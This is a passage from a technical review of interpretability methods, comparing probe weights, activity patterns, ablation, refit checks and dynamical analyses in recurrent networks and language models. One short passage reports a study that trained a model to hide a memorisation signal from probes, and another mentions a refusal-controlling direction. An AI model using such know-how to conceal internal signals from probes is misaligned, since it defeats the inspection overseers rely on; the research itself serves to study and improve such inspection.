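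The pattern is still better than the weights for changing the memory. Adding the pattern, (1.8, 0.8), to the state raises the stored value by 1, since ℓ·(1.8, 0.8) = 1. It also raises f by 0.8, but only 0.025 of that remains after five steps. Adding enough of the weight vector to raise the probe's reading by 1 raises the stored value by 1.84 instead.

### Edits based on weights and on mean differences

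Common ways to edit a language model use either patterns or probe weights. Contrastive activation addition adds a pattern, the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts. Researchers have used the same kind of difference to find a direction that controls refusal. Nanda and colleagues' edits to Othello-GPT and Emneby and colleagues' transplants used probe weights instead.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared a whole range of directions between the two. For two groups of texts with mean difference Δμ and average within-group covariance Σ, they used

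w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

A small λ gives something close to a classifier's weights, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. λ was measured in multiples of the average variance per dimension. The strength of each edit was set so that every edit changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

In tests of truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the best direction for prediction was near λ = 1 in all six cases, and the best for editing was between about 10 and 316. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction changed the model's preference for the true answer 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. The mean difference, at the other end of the range, was a poor probe, with a ranking score of 0.60 to 0.89 across the two concepts, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best direction.

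The results for sentiment were less clear. Intermediate directions had effects 27 to 56% larger than the mean difference did, but this advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for fitting and editing. The best direction for editing was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. Their experiments concern steering, not memory, but they involve the same trade-off between weights and patterns as the two-unit network.

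A theorem in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) supports the mean difference, Δμ, as the safest choice when the model reads the concept as a weighted sum whose weights the researcher doesn't know. Every readout that distinguishes the two groups on average increases along Δμ, while for any direction not parallel to Δμ, at least one of these readouts stays the same or decreases. A researcher who can calculate ℓ and r for a memory doesn't need to guard against every possible readout, and can leave out the correlated temporary activity.

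Probe weights can still work well as edit directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained four probes on different kinds of conflict between instructions and averaged their weights. Adding this average to the activations raised the study's score for how a model resolves such conflicts from 0.132 to 0.530. The direction that separated the data best raised it only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. At one edit strength, the four separate probes scored 0.11 to 0.26, while their average scored 0.395. Averaging may have cancelled correlations specific to one kind of conflict.

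Sometimes neither kind of vector works. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter transformer to solve arithmetic puzzles by trying steps and backtracking. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with a ranking score of about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning. The researchers then tried to improve the reasoning with probe weights, mean differences and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. None improved it consistently, so a poor choice of estimator can't be the whole explanation. The model's activations may contain information about how well a search is going without containing any single direction that improves the search.

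The choice between a probe and a dynamical method can also affect which part of the state a researcher picks out. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a recurrent network with two hidden vectors. In mazes, transplants showed that one vector carried the partly solved path more strongly than the other, but probe accuracy did not differ in the same way.

### Predicting the activations from the variables

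Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, propose reversing the regression, so that an encoding probe predicts the activations from a set of labelled features together. The researcher then removes one feature, refits the regression, and measures how much less of the variance in the activations it explains. Mante and colleagues also ran their regressions on the monkeys' neurons in this direction.

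In the two-unit network, an encoding probe given only s returns the pattern (1.8, 0.8). If it is also given f, it returns (1, 0) for s, which is exactly the write direction, and (1, 1) for f. The recording noise doesn't bias this result, because it is now in the quantity the regression predicts, not in the predictors. However, the researcher must know about f and have a label for it. If f is left out, the probe attributes part of the temporary response to the stored value.

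Shen and colleagues used the method to compare how much different features contribute to a representation. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet speech sounds explained more of the activations than speaker identity did. After the model was trained further to identify speakers, its top layers consisted almost entirely of speaker information. Ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from those layers, but the sounds explained hardly any of the variance.

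They also found that grammatical features explained some variance that word meanings did not, in both speech and text models. This partly answers the common objection that a probe for grammar may only be detecting words.

A large contribution does not show that a feature is stored, though. With both features, an encoding probe on the two-unit network leaves 4% of the variance unexplained. Removing the stored value s raises this to 12%, while removing the temporary response f raises it to 19%. By this measure, f contributes about twice as much as s, because it appears in both units. Shen and colleagues describe their method as observational and note that a feature's measured contribution depends on which other features the researcher includes and how many dimensions each has.

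### Networks where reading and writing use the same direction

The read and write directions are the same whenever J is symmetric, because its left and right eigenvectors are then the same. *ORGaNICs* (2018), a model of working memory, has two perpendicular eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of 1 and uses the same two vectors to write the input and to read it back after the delay. Even here, a probe can pick out a different direction, because correlated activity and noise affect its weights whether or not J is symmetric.

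Training may favour this arrangement on simple tasks. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied linear networks that had to reproduce a number after a delay. When they minimised the size of the weights, the best recurrent matrix for all but short delays had the form

W = α c cᵀ,

where c is the output's readout vector and α is just below 1. The input, the slow mode and the readout all lie along c. Ordinary gradient descent from small initial weights finds a similar solution.

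Minimising activity instead of weights gave a very different network, in which the input started as a small signal and grew as it passed through a chain of directions, reaching the readout at the right moment. Qian and Pehlevan nudged the state along each direction during the delay and calculated the effect on the final output. The directions that most affected the output were not the ones with the most variance. A method that keeps only the leading principal components could therefore discard the important part of the memory before fitting either a probe or the dynamics.

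These highly efficient networks were also very sensitive to noise. The researchers suggest that a compromise between efficiency and robustness could explain recordings from an area of motor cortex, where activity with little variance has a large effect on behaviour. An agent trained in the usual way on a short T-maze is probably closer to the aligned solution, but a complicated task or a penalty on activity could change that.

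### Delays, distractors and decorrelated inputs

A researcher with a real network can change the data so that the competing explanations make different predictions. The table shows how probes fitted to different kinds of data from the two-unit network perform on all three kinds without refitting. The noise is the same throughout.

| Readout | Weights | R² when f correlates with s | R² after f has faded | R² when f is independent |
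|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted with correlated f | (0.65, −0.34) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Probe fitted after f has faded | (0.91, 0) | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Probe fitted with independent f | (0.84, −0.76) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Left eigenvector ℓ | (1, −1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Testing memory after a delay doesn't expose the faulty probe in the first row, which still scores slightly better than ℓ. Fitting a new probe after the delay is riskier, because once f has faded, the second unit contains only noise and the probe gives it no weight. The new probe then points along the write direction and cannot subtract a new temporary response. It scores highest of all in quiet conditions but has almost no accuracy when a distractor arrives.

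Fitting with independent f works much better. The probe is less than 3 degrees from ℓ and scores at least 0.84 in every condition, and the pattern becomes exactly (1, 0), the write direction. To get such data in the T-maze, the researcher could follow each cue with random observations that have the same distribution for both cues. Some of these should be distractors that strongly affect the hidden state but carry no information about where to turn. The researcher should then test the probe at several delays and with kinds of distractor absent from the fitting data.

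If the probe and the dynamics still pick out different directions, the most useful transplant is between two runs with the same cue and different distractors. An edit that changes only the stored cue should have no effect in this case, either immediately or at the junction.

Randomising the inputs can't remove every correlation, because the network may generate some of the correlated activity from the stored value itself. Suppose the update for the temporary response becomes

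f(t+1) = 0.5 f(t) + 0.5 s.

Now f settles at s instead of fading. The read direction is still (1, −1), but the write direction becomes (2, 1), because any lasting change in s produces an equal change in f. In the original network f was a leftover, but here it is part of how the memory appears in the state. A delay after the distractors stop distinguishes the two cases, because the pattern approaches (1, 0) if f is a leftover and (2, 1) if the stored value sustains it.

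## Whether removing a probe's direction shows what the network needs

Many researchers test a probe's direction by ablation, which is simpler than a transplant. They remove the direction from the network's state h while the network runs, replacing h with h − (w·h)w, where w is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. They then measure how much worse the network does at its task.

Ablating a probe's direction often fails to remove the variable, and it is easy to check whether it has. Researchers usually take a large drop in the network's accuracy after the ablation to mean that the network needs the variable, and no drop to mean that it doesn't, but both conclusions assume that the variable was removed.

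### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned deletion into a systematic test. They wanted to know which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. Since one probe's direction might not contain everything about a property, they used a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
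2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights multiply to zero. This classifier can then no longer tell the labels apart.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and delete its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does almost no better than always guessing the most common label.

They then passed the remaining activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. Deleting many directions could damage any network, so for comparison they also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was high, about 94%, because in this experiment the word to predict was visible in the input.

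| Property | Accuracy of linear probe | Directions deleted | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
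| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet deleting this information from BERT did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Elazar and colleagues note that BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations left only 30, and random deletion was almost as harmful.

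Deletion can also remove properties that correlate with the target property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the ablated model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%. This suggests that deleting grammatical relations had removed other information too. The retraining itself also helped, though, since it improved the model by 3 to 4 points even without deletion.

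### Training a new probe after the ablation

According to Jiang, it is more common to delete a single direction and stop there. He tested whether this removes the variable, using three tasks in which a network has to update a value at every step:

- **Parity:** whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- **Permutations:** the current order of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations.
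- **Bracket depth:** how many brackets are currently open, up to ten.

He trained four-layer transformers, Mamba and Mamba-2 models, LSTMs and GRUs on sequences of 40 symbols, with four random seeds for each combination of task and architecture. The activations had 128 dimensions. He also fine-tuned pretrained models with 130 to 410 million parameters.

For the refit check, Jiang deleted the probe's direction and trained a new probe on the ablated activations. In one Mamba model trained on parity, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988. In a transformer trained on bracket depth, both probes scored 1.000. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of the 60 small networks. For tasks with more than two answers, a probe has several weight vectors, and deleting all of them made no difference either.

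Jiang explains the result with two units that both hold the same variable y, so h = (y, y). Suppose the probe uses only the first unit. Deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second unit. The network fails if its later layers use the first unit, even though y is still there, and works normally if they use the second, even though it may depend on y completely. So whether the network fails after the deletion doesn't show whether it needs y.

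The variable doesn't have to be stored twice for this to happen. Let c = Cov(h, s) be the covariance between each unit and a stored value s. Up to scale, this is the activity pattern described in the previous section. After the ablation, the covariance is

c − (w·c)w,

which is zero only if c is parallel to w. Otherwise some of the ablated activations still vary with s, and a new regression can use them. Probe weights and activity patterns usually differ, so deleting the weights usually leaves something behind.

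Deleting the pattern itself prevents linear regression from recovering the variable, because the covariance between the variable and the remaining state is then exactly zero. Deleting one direction is enough if the variable is a single number or has two values, such as parity. Belrose and colleagues (2023) use this idea in LEACE, which removes a labelled concept in one calculation instead of many rounds of probing.

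### Deleting the stored value from the two-unit network

In the two-unit network from the previous section, h = (s + f, f), where s is permanent and f halves at every step. The read direction is (1, −1). Deleting it leaves

h' = (f + s/2)(1, 1).

The ablation removes the stored value from the slow mode, because the first unit minus the second is now zero. But both units still hold s/2, in a pattern that halves at every step. If f had faded before the ablation, and each recorded unit has noise with a variance of 0.1 as before, a new probe has an R² of 0.83 right after the ablation, 0.56 one step later, 0.24 after two steps and 0.07 after three.

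An agent that needs s fifty steps after the ablation has lost it by then. A probe refit immediately after the ablation would still find s, so the researcher might wrongly dismiss the agent's failure at the junction. To study memory, the researcher should therefore refit the probe again at the step where the network uses the value.

Deleting the write direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, f). This removes s completely, but the slow mode now holds −f, so the network permanently stores a wrong value unless f has already faded. To remove s and nothing else, the researcher has to measure along ℓ and subtract along r, as in the transplant for a slow mode:

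h' = h − r(ℓ·h)/(ℓ·r) = (f, f).

Iterative nullspace projection is much less precise. If f is independent of s, the method deletes (1, −1) in the first round and (1, 1) in the second, destroying the whole state to remove one number. This may partly explain why the method often deletes dozens or hundreds of directions, and why the comparison with random directions is so important.

### Does full deletion reverse the conclusion?

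Jiang repeated his experiment with iterative nullspace projection, deleting up to 100 directions in the small networks and 256 in the pretrained ones. The table shows some of the results. A relative drop of 1 means the network's accuracy fell to chance.

| Task | Network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Relative drop | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 of 128 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
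| Parity | Mamba | 72 of 128 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 of 128 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Permutations | Mamba-2 | 77 of 128 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Bracket depth | Transformer | 100 of 128 | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 0.538 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.013 |

On parity and permutations, deleting one direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that the networks did not need the variable. Deleting the larger subspace produced a relative drop of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and small architecture. Jiang concludes that the networks did depend on these representations, and that the earlier result came from an inadequate test. (One of his appendices gives larger single-direction drops on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer,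 so the contrast may be less extreme than this.)

The reversal on these two tasks is less surprising given where Jiang made the deletion. For every architecture except the GRU, this was the last layer, because the variable first became readable there. Only the output layer follows, possibly after a normalisation step, and it has to produce the same label as the probe. If no linear classifier can find the parity in the activations, an ordinary linear output layer will probably fail too.

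One of the Mamba networks is puzzling because it still solved the task after Jiang deleted 23 directions, even though a new probe then scored 0.514 on parity. The normalisation step might have made the information readable again, but Jiang did not test this.

The transformer trained on bracket depth is a better test, because it had three more layers after the deletion. Deleting 100 directions was very harmful even when they were chosen at random. When 32 were deleted, the relative drop was 0.83 for the probe's directions and 0.04 for random ones. This is good evidence that the later layers use something in those 32 directions. It does not fully establish that they need the bracket depth, because some of it was still readable after 100 directions were deleted.

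Jiang deleted directions from the residual stream between layers, not from the recurrent state that each layer carries to the next step. In the last layer, deleting a direction from the stream cannot affect the recurrent state. To learn where a network stores a value over time, a researcher would have to delete directions from the recurrent state itself and then let the network run.

### When a low score comes from the method

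The procedure itself can make the drop in accuracy small. Researchers often rescale every unit to the same variance before training a probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale divides each one by its unit's standard deviation, so units that hardly vary get large weights. Deleting a direction dominated by those units barely changes the activations. In the pretrained Mamba model trained on parity, the probe's direction had no more variance than a random one, and deleting it reduced accuracy by only 0.02%. Deleting the larger subspace produced a relative drop of 0.89.

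The choice of layer can matter just as much. When several layers have perfect probe accuracy, a program that picks "the best layer" is choosing among tied layers. On bracket depth, it picked layer 2 for two of the small Mamba networks and layer 3 for the other two. Deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy by 12 to 14% at layer 2 but had no effect on it at layer 3, so the networks seemed to differ only because the program had picked different layers. Jiang now uses the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a point of the best.

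The layer where a probe is most accurate is not the layer where deleting its direction reduces the model's accuracy most, and the difference can be large. On bracket depth, the probe for Mamba-130M was most accurate at layer 23 (99.0%), where deleting its direction reduced the model's accuracy by 0.7%. Deleting the probe's direction at layer 19 reduced it by 46%. In Pythia-410M, the best probe was at layer 22 and the largest drop was at layer 9. The drops varied a lot between training runs and came from deleting single directions, so they show where the network is fragile, not where it needs the variable.

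In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found a similar mismatch for stored facts. They used causal tracing, which corrupts the input and then restores the original activations at one layer at a time to see which layer brings back the right answer. The layers it identified were not reliably the best places to edit the model's weights to change the fact. Restoring an answer and rewriting it are different tests, and the best location may differ between them.

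### Two recent findings in light of the refit check

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* studies a recurrent network with two hidden states that also solves Sudoku puzzles. Linear probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a digit broke a rule, but deleting the probes' directions had no more effect than deleting random ones. The researchers concluded that the network does not especially depend on the directions the probes found.

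This is a reasonable claim about those directions, but it doesn't show that the network doesn't use information about whether a digit breaks a rule. The study doesn't report training a new probe after the deletion, and there are signs that one would have succeeded. In mazes, probes for five properties of individual cells were 78 to 85% accurate, but training the same probe with another random seed gave an almost unrelated direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02 to 0.19. If very different directions can all predict a property, the property can probably still be read after one of them is deleted.

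The same study shows that even deleting an entire state can understate its importance. In mazes, setting one hidden state to zero at a single step reduced the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 percentage points. Replacing it with the state from another maze reduced the share by 43 to 56 points from step 4 onwards. The network receives the maze again at every update, so it can probably rebuild a missing state, whereas a state from another maze leads it towards the wrong path.

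The second finding concerns memorised text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained probes to distinguish passages that the language model Pythia-70M had memorised, such as the text of software licences, from paraphrases that it had not. They tested each probe on a passage left out of that probe's training. To allow for ordinary differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of a similar probe trained to distinguish two sets of paraphrases. The difference in accuracy was 0.643 at the fourth layer.

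When Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction there, the gap fell to 0.161, but the model could still recite the passages. The passages' log-probability fell by at most 0.116 nats per token, making each token at most about 11% less likely. They concluded that the direction that reveals memorisation is separate from the mechanism that produces the text.

They don't state whether the figure of 0.161 came from a new probe. Either way, the deletion was incomplete, because a gap remained at that layer and part of the original gap returned two layers later. In another version of the method, they trained a new probe after each deletion and had to delete four directions to bring probe accuracy below 0.55. Deleting all four changed scores on five general benchmarks by at most 2.9 points, but those benchmarks don't test recitation.

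Their conclusion may well be right, since a model could recite a passage without using any signal that the passage is familiar. But the single-direction experiment shows only that recitation does not depend much on that direction at that layer.

Rupa and Andy also found that the refit check can go wrong. After they trained the model to hide the signal, a new probe misclassified every unseen passage. Reversing the probe's answers would make them all correct, so an accuracy of zero does not show that the signal was erased. They therefore report the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher. This raises the score that a useless probe gets by chance, so they compare the result with probes trained on shuffled labels instead of with 50%.

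### Large effects for the wrong reason

An ablation can also cause a large drop in performance when the network does not use the deleted direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes this problem for transplants that switch on a normally dormant pathway.

The same thing can happen with deletion in the three-unit agent from the section on transplants. The agent turns right when m + 3b is positive. Normally b is zero, so only m matters. With the cue "right", its state (a, b, m) is (1, 0, 1). Deleting the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the state to (0.5, −0.5, 1), so m + 3b is −0.5 and the agent turns left. The same deletion makes it turn right when the cue is "left".

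The agent's success rate falls from 100% to zero, although m still holds the correct cue. If the ablation had removed the cue, the agent would have guessed and been right about half the time. A refit check would also show that the cue remains, because a new probe could still read it perfectly.

Wu and colleagues (2024) replied that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because some intuitively good explanations also meet the definition. They argued that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. In the three-unit agent, b's pathway is clearly dormant because b is exactly zero in ordinary runs. In a trained network, a unit like b might vary slightly and contribute a little to the output, making it less clear whether to call its pathway dormant. Researchers on either side of this dispute can still measure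 how far an intervention moves the state outside its normal range.

### Which results would support necessity

The refit check and the network's behaviour have to be read together.

| New probe after ablation | Network's performance | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Still accurate | Falls | The network is sensitive to the deleted direction, but may not need the variable |
| Still accurate | Unchanged | The test doesn't show whether the network needs the variable |
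| At chance | Falls much more than with random directions | The network probably needs the variable, or something deleted with it |
| At chance | Unchanged | The network doesn't need the variable in a linearly readable form at that place and time |

In the T-maze, the most convincing result would be that, after the cue is ablated halfway down the corridor, the agent still walks to the junction normally but turns correctly only half the time. Newly trained probes should fail to decode the cue both immediately after the ablation and at the junction. Deleting a random subspace of the same size and similar variance should have little effect. Putting the correct value back into the deleted subspace should restore the correct turn, and putting in the opposite value should reverse it. This last test helps rule out that the damage came from other information the ablation removed.

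Even this would not show that the network computes along the deleted directions. Jiang points out that a network may use a quantity along directions that only partly overlap with those from which a probe can read it.

Iterative nullspace projection also removes only what a linear probe can read. The first section described a network that holds a coin toss s in one unit and its product with the cue, sc, in another. A linear probe for the cue performs at chance on this network, so the procedure stops before deleting anything. A researcher who saw the probe fail and the network's performance stay the same would conclude that the network doesn't need the cue, even if it multiplies the two units to choose every turn.

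Jiang compared his linear probes with small nonlinear ones, which improved accuracy by at most 0.75 points at the layers that mattered. But he did this before the deletion, when the linear probes were already above 99% accuracy and had almost no room to improve. A nonlinear probe would be more informative after the deletion, when the linear ones have failed. Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) tried to extend the deletion method to nonlinear probes, and found that blocking one kind of probe did not stop another kind from recovering the information.

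## Whether slow activity is stored information

Dynamical methods find activity that lasts, but lasting activity is not always a stored value. It may be a constant background that is the same in every run, or it may follow a slowly changing input. It may also be a copy of something the network keeps elsewhere and rereads at every step.

### Slow directions in Gemma-2-2B

In an exploratory study posted on a web forum in June 2026, a researcher searched for slow directions in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The researcher used the residual stream at layer 12, which has 2,304 numbers per token, for 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each.

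The researcher used the time-lagged analysis described earlier, but combined several lags. If M is the combined lagged covariance, made symmetric, the directions v solve

M v = λ [C(0) + εI] v,

where C(0) is the ordinary covariance and ε is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

The researcher then measured each direction's timescale on new documents by subtracting the direction's average within each document and counting the tokens until its correlation with its earlier values fell below a threshold. The 90th percentile timescale was 17 tokens among 256 time-lagged directions, compared with one token among 512 random directions and among the 256 principal components with the most variance.

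About 31 directions accounted for about 80% of the excess persistence, meaning the total timescale above that of a typical random direction. Random combinations of the 31 had a median timescale of 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 for combinations of the top 31 principal components. The slowest direction had a timescale of 492 tokens.

When the researcher shuffled the tokens within each document, the 90th percentile fell from 17 tokens to one. The slow activity therefore depends on the order of the words, not just on which words a document contains. But text itself has slow structure. Suppose a direction responds only to the current token and is active on legal terms. On a web page that ends with a privacy notice, it would be active throughout the notice and inactive elsewhere. Shuffling would scatter the legal terms over the page, so the direction would look slow before the shuffle and fast after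 it, even though it holds no memory of earlier tokens.

The measurement could also miss a real memory, because subtracting each document's average deletes any value that the model holds constant throughout.

### Two ways to remove the same persistence

The study also measured how much persistence remained after removing directions from the recorded activations. Removing the slow directions, which were fitted to separate documents, eliminated nearly all of the persistence. Removing the same number of top principal components eliminated just as much, while removing 256 random directions hardly changed it.

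This is surprising because the two sets of directions overlap little. The top 31 principal components contain only 9% of the 31-dimensional slow subspace, and the top 256 contain 52%. Each principal component is also fast on its own.

A combination of fast components can be slow. Suppose 20 uncorrelated signals have equal variance. One is slow, with a correlation of 0.9 between its values ten tokens apart, and the others have no correlation over that distance. If 20 components each contain an equal share of every signal, each component has a correlation of only 0.9/20 = 0.045 with its value ten tokens earlier. The right weighted sum of the components recovers the slow signal, with its correlation of 0.9. Deleting the components therefore destroys the slow signal, although none of them is slow. So if persistence disappears after a deletion, that is weak evidence that the deleted directions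 store a value.

To learn what the slow directions represent, the researcher read passages where they were strongly active. Most labels described a document's style, subject area or format, such as legal boilerplate, or traces of web scraping. The researcher tentatively concluded that the directions mostly track the kind of document, and that there was no evidence yet of variables the model updates as it reasons.

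These are useful exploratory results, but they cover one layer of one model on one collection of text. The researcher made the deletions in saved activations and did not change a slow direction while the model was running, so the study includes no causal test.

### Does the model add anything to the slowness of the text?

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, give evidence that it does. They measured the average dot product between a layer's activations at two tokens a distance τ apart, after centring and rescaling the activations:

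c(τ) = E[a(t−τ) · a(t)].

Before the first layer, c(τ) depends only on the tokens and is close to how much more often than chance the same token occurs at both positions. In deeper layers of the language model Gemma 2 9B, c(τ) decayed more slowly. A direction that responded only to slow features of individual tokens would not explain this difference between layers.

To see what causes the slow activity, they trained a five-layer transformer on artificial sentences with a known structure. Each sentence came from a tree in which a symbol at the top produced two symbols, each of those produced two more, and so on down to 32 tokens. A symbol higher in the tree therefore governs a longer stretch of the sentence. Regressing the activations on all the symbols showed that deeper layers represented higher symbols, and kept representing each one over much of the stretch it governed. In the fourth layer,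 the symbols that this account predicted explained 55 to 95% of the measured c(τ), depending on the distance.

The true structure is unknown in language models, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used features found by sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few active features. Layers whose features lasted longer also had larger c(τ), and removing the long-lasting features lowered c(τ). The second result is nearly guaranteed, because removing slow components from a signal generally makes the signal change faster.

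So the slow activity comes partly from inferences that the model makes about a passage and represents at token after token. But c(τ) would be the same whether the model carried an inference forward or recomputed it at each token.

### Looking up the same value at every token

In a transformer, as described earlier, the residual stream receives information from previous tokens only through the cache. If a(t, ℓ) is the activation at token t after layer ℓ, then

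a(t, ℓ) = G[a(t, ℓ−1), cache of layer ℓ up to token t].

The previous token's activation a(t−1, ℓ) does not appear on the right side, so the residual stream alone is not a closed dynamical system. A matrix fitted to its changes from token to token therefore describes a correlation, not the model's update.

Suppose the first token contains a cue, and at every later token an attention head fetches the cue and adds it to the residual stream along a direction u. The activity along u never changes, so any method that fits the recordings will find an eigenvalue of 1. If we reverse the cue along u at token 50, the head still fetches the original cue from token 1 at token 51, so the edit has no lasting effect on the activity along u. Editing the cache entry for token 1 would change that activity at every token after the edit.

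The model could also copy a value from each token to the next, but only a limited number of times. An attention layer reads entries computed from the output of the layer below, so each copy moves the value up one layer. By layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a value can have been copied only about a dozen times, so to travel 492 tokens it would need at least one jump of about 40 tokens. Any information that layer 12 has from hundreds of tokens earlier must therefore have arrived through at least one fairly long lookup. The forum study also found that the slow directions lay unusually close to the directions in which attention layers write, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

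A repeated lookup still requires memory, because the transformer's cache is its hidden state. But a researcher who finds the value along u in the residual stream would be wrong to conclude that the model stores it there.

### The state sink

Recurrent layers do carry a state forward, but slow activity in that state can still be uninformative if it is nearly the same for every prompt. One such component, which Ma and colleagues call the state sink, holds most of the energy in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's memory matrices. It forms even when the input is random tokens. Across the five hybrid models they studied, sinks held between 69% and 99.7% of the states' total energy.

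The sink forms because the vectors that a head writes have a large part in common. Let v̄ be the head's average value vector, and split each new value into a multiple of v̄ and a perpendicular remainder:

v(t) = ω(t) v̄ + ε(t).

With the keys and gates fixed, the update is linear in the values, so the matrix splits in the same way:

S(t) = a(t) v̄ᵀ + C(t),
a(t) = Φ(t) a(t−1) + β(t) ω(t) k(t),
C(t) = Φ(t) C(t−1) + β(t) k(t) ε(t)ᵀ.

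The term a(t)v̄ᵀ is the sink, and Ma and colleagues call C(t) the content. On ordinary text ω(t) averages 1, so contributions to the sink tend to add up, while those to the content partly cancel. The difference can be large. For example, if a single number is multiplied by 0.99 at each step before the input is added, a constant input of 1 builds it up to 100, while random inputs of +1 and −1 give it a typical size of only about 7.

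Both parts decay through the same Φ, so its eigenvalues don't identify which part is background. The sink lasts because each new token writes it again, not because the update preserves it especially well. In the median head, the average decay corresponds to a lifetime of about 17 tokens, which leaves roughly 0.2% of a token's contribution after 100 tokens. Yet in the four layers where Ma and colleagues tracked the sink, it stayed about the same size from 256 tokens to the end of 3,584-token prompts.

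The sink depends partly on the prompt, because a(t) depends on the prompt's keys. Taking the sink from a prompt of random tokens raised the loss by 0.017 nats per token, compared with 0.002 for the average over other ordinary prompts. But most of the information the head has taken from the prompt is in the content, where a median of six directions hold 90% of the energy.

Ma and colleagues also deleted the content and kept the sink. A single deletion at the end of the prompt raised the loss by only 0.067, partly because the model filled the state with new content as it processed later tokens. Deleting the content after every token raised the loss by 1.66. Deleting it only once can therefore make the informative part of a state look about as unimportant as the background.

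### False attractors from partial recordings

A network can also store information in units that the researcher did not record. For example, a network might have a chain of 50 units in which each unit passes its value to the next and then resets to zero. An output unit with no connection to itself sums the values in the chain. A cue of +1 or −1 that enters the first unit takes 50 steps to move down the chain, and the output unit shows the cue for 50 steps.

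Every eigenvalue of the network is zero, but a researcher who records only the output unit and fits o(t+1) = A o(t) gets A = 49/50 = 0.98, which looks like a slow mode with a time constant of about 50 steps. If the researcher reversed the output unit at step 20, the change would last in a line attractor, but here the chain would restore the old value at the next step.

Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, showed that standard methods from neuroscience can mistake a chain for a line attractor. They simulated one network of each kind, both of which summed an input over time. They then recorded 5% of the neurons in each and fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions to each set of recordings. Both models reproduced the recordings very well, and both appeared to be line attractors.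 In each model, the longest time constant was more than 64 times the next longest, and neuroscientists have treated a ratio of 2 as enough to identify a line attractor.

A small linear model can't contain a long chain, so it can produce slow activity only through a large eigenvalue. Qian and colleagues found that when the number of recorded units stays fixed and the hidden part of the chain gets longer, the fitted model recovers the connections among the recorded units. But it also gives the unit next to the hidden part a self-connection with a strength close to 1, which replaces the slow input from the hidden units.

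The problem does not affect every network. When the true network had symmetric weights, partial recording did not exaggerate the longest time constant, and the fits recovered real line attractors. But fits to other networks without slow modes contained false lines and planes of slow states. Some fits to nonlinear networks also contained false fixed points or cycles. Qian and colleagues found mismatches between the fitted and true attractors with four fitting methods, and adding units to the fitted model to represent unrecorded neurons did not remove the effect.

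Researchers who study artificial networks can usually record every unit, and with complete recordings and no regularisation the linear fit recovers the true update. They can still recreate the problem by keeping only a few principal components, or by recording one tensor without another, such as the residual stream without the cache.

### A decoded variable with the wrong dynamics

The cases so far involved slow activity that was explained incorrectly. A model can also contain an accurate copy of a variable but get its dynamics wrong.

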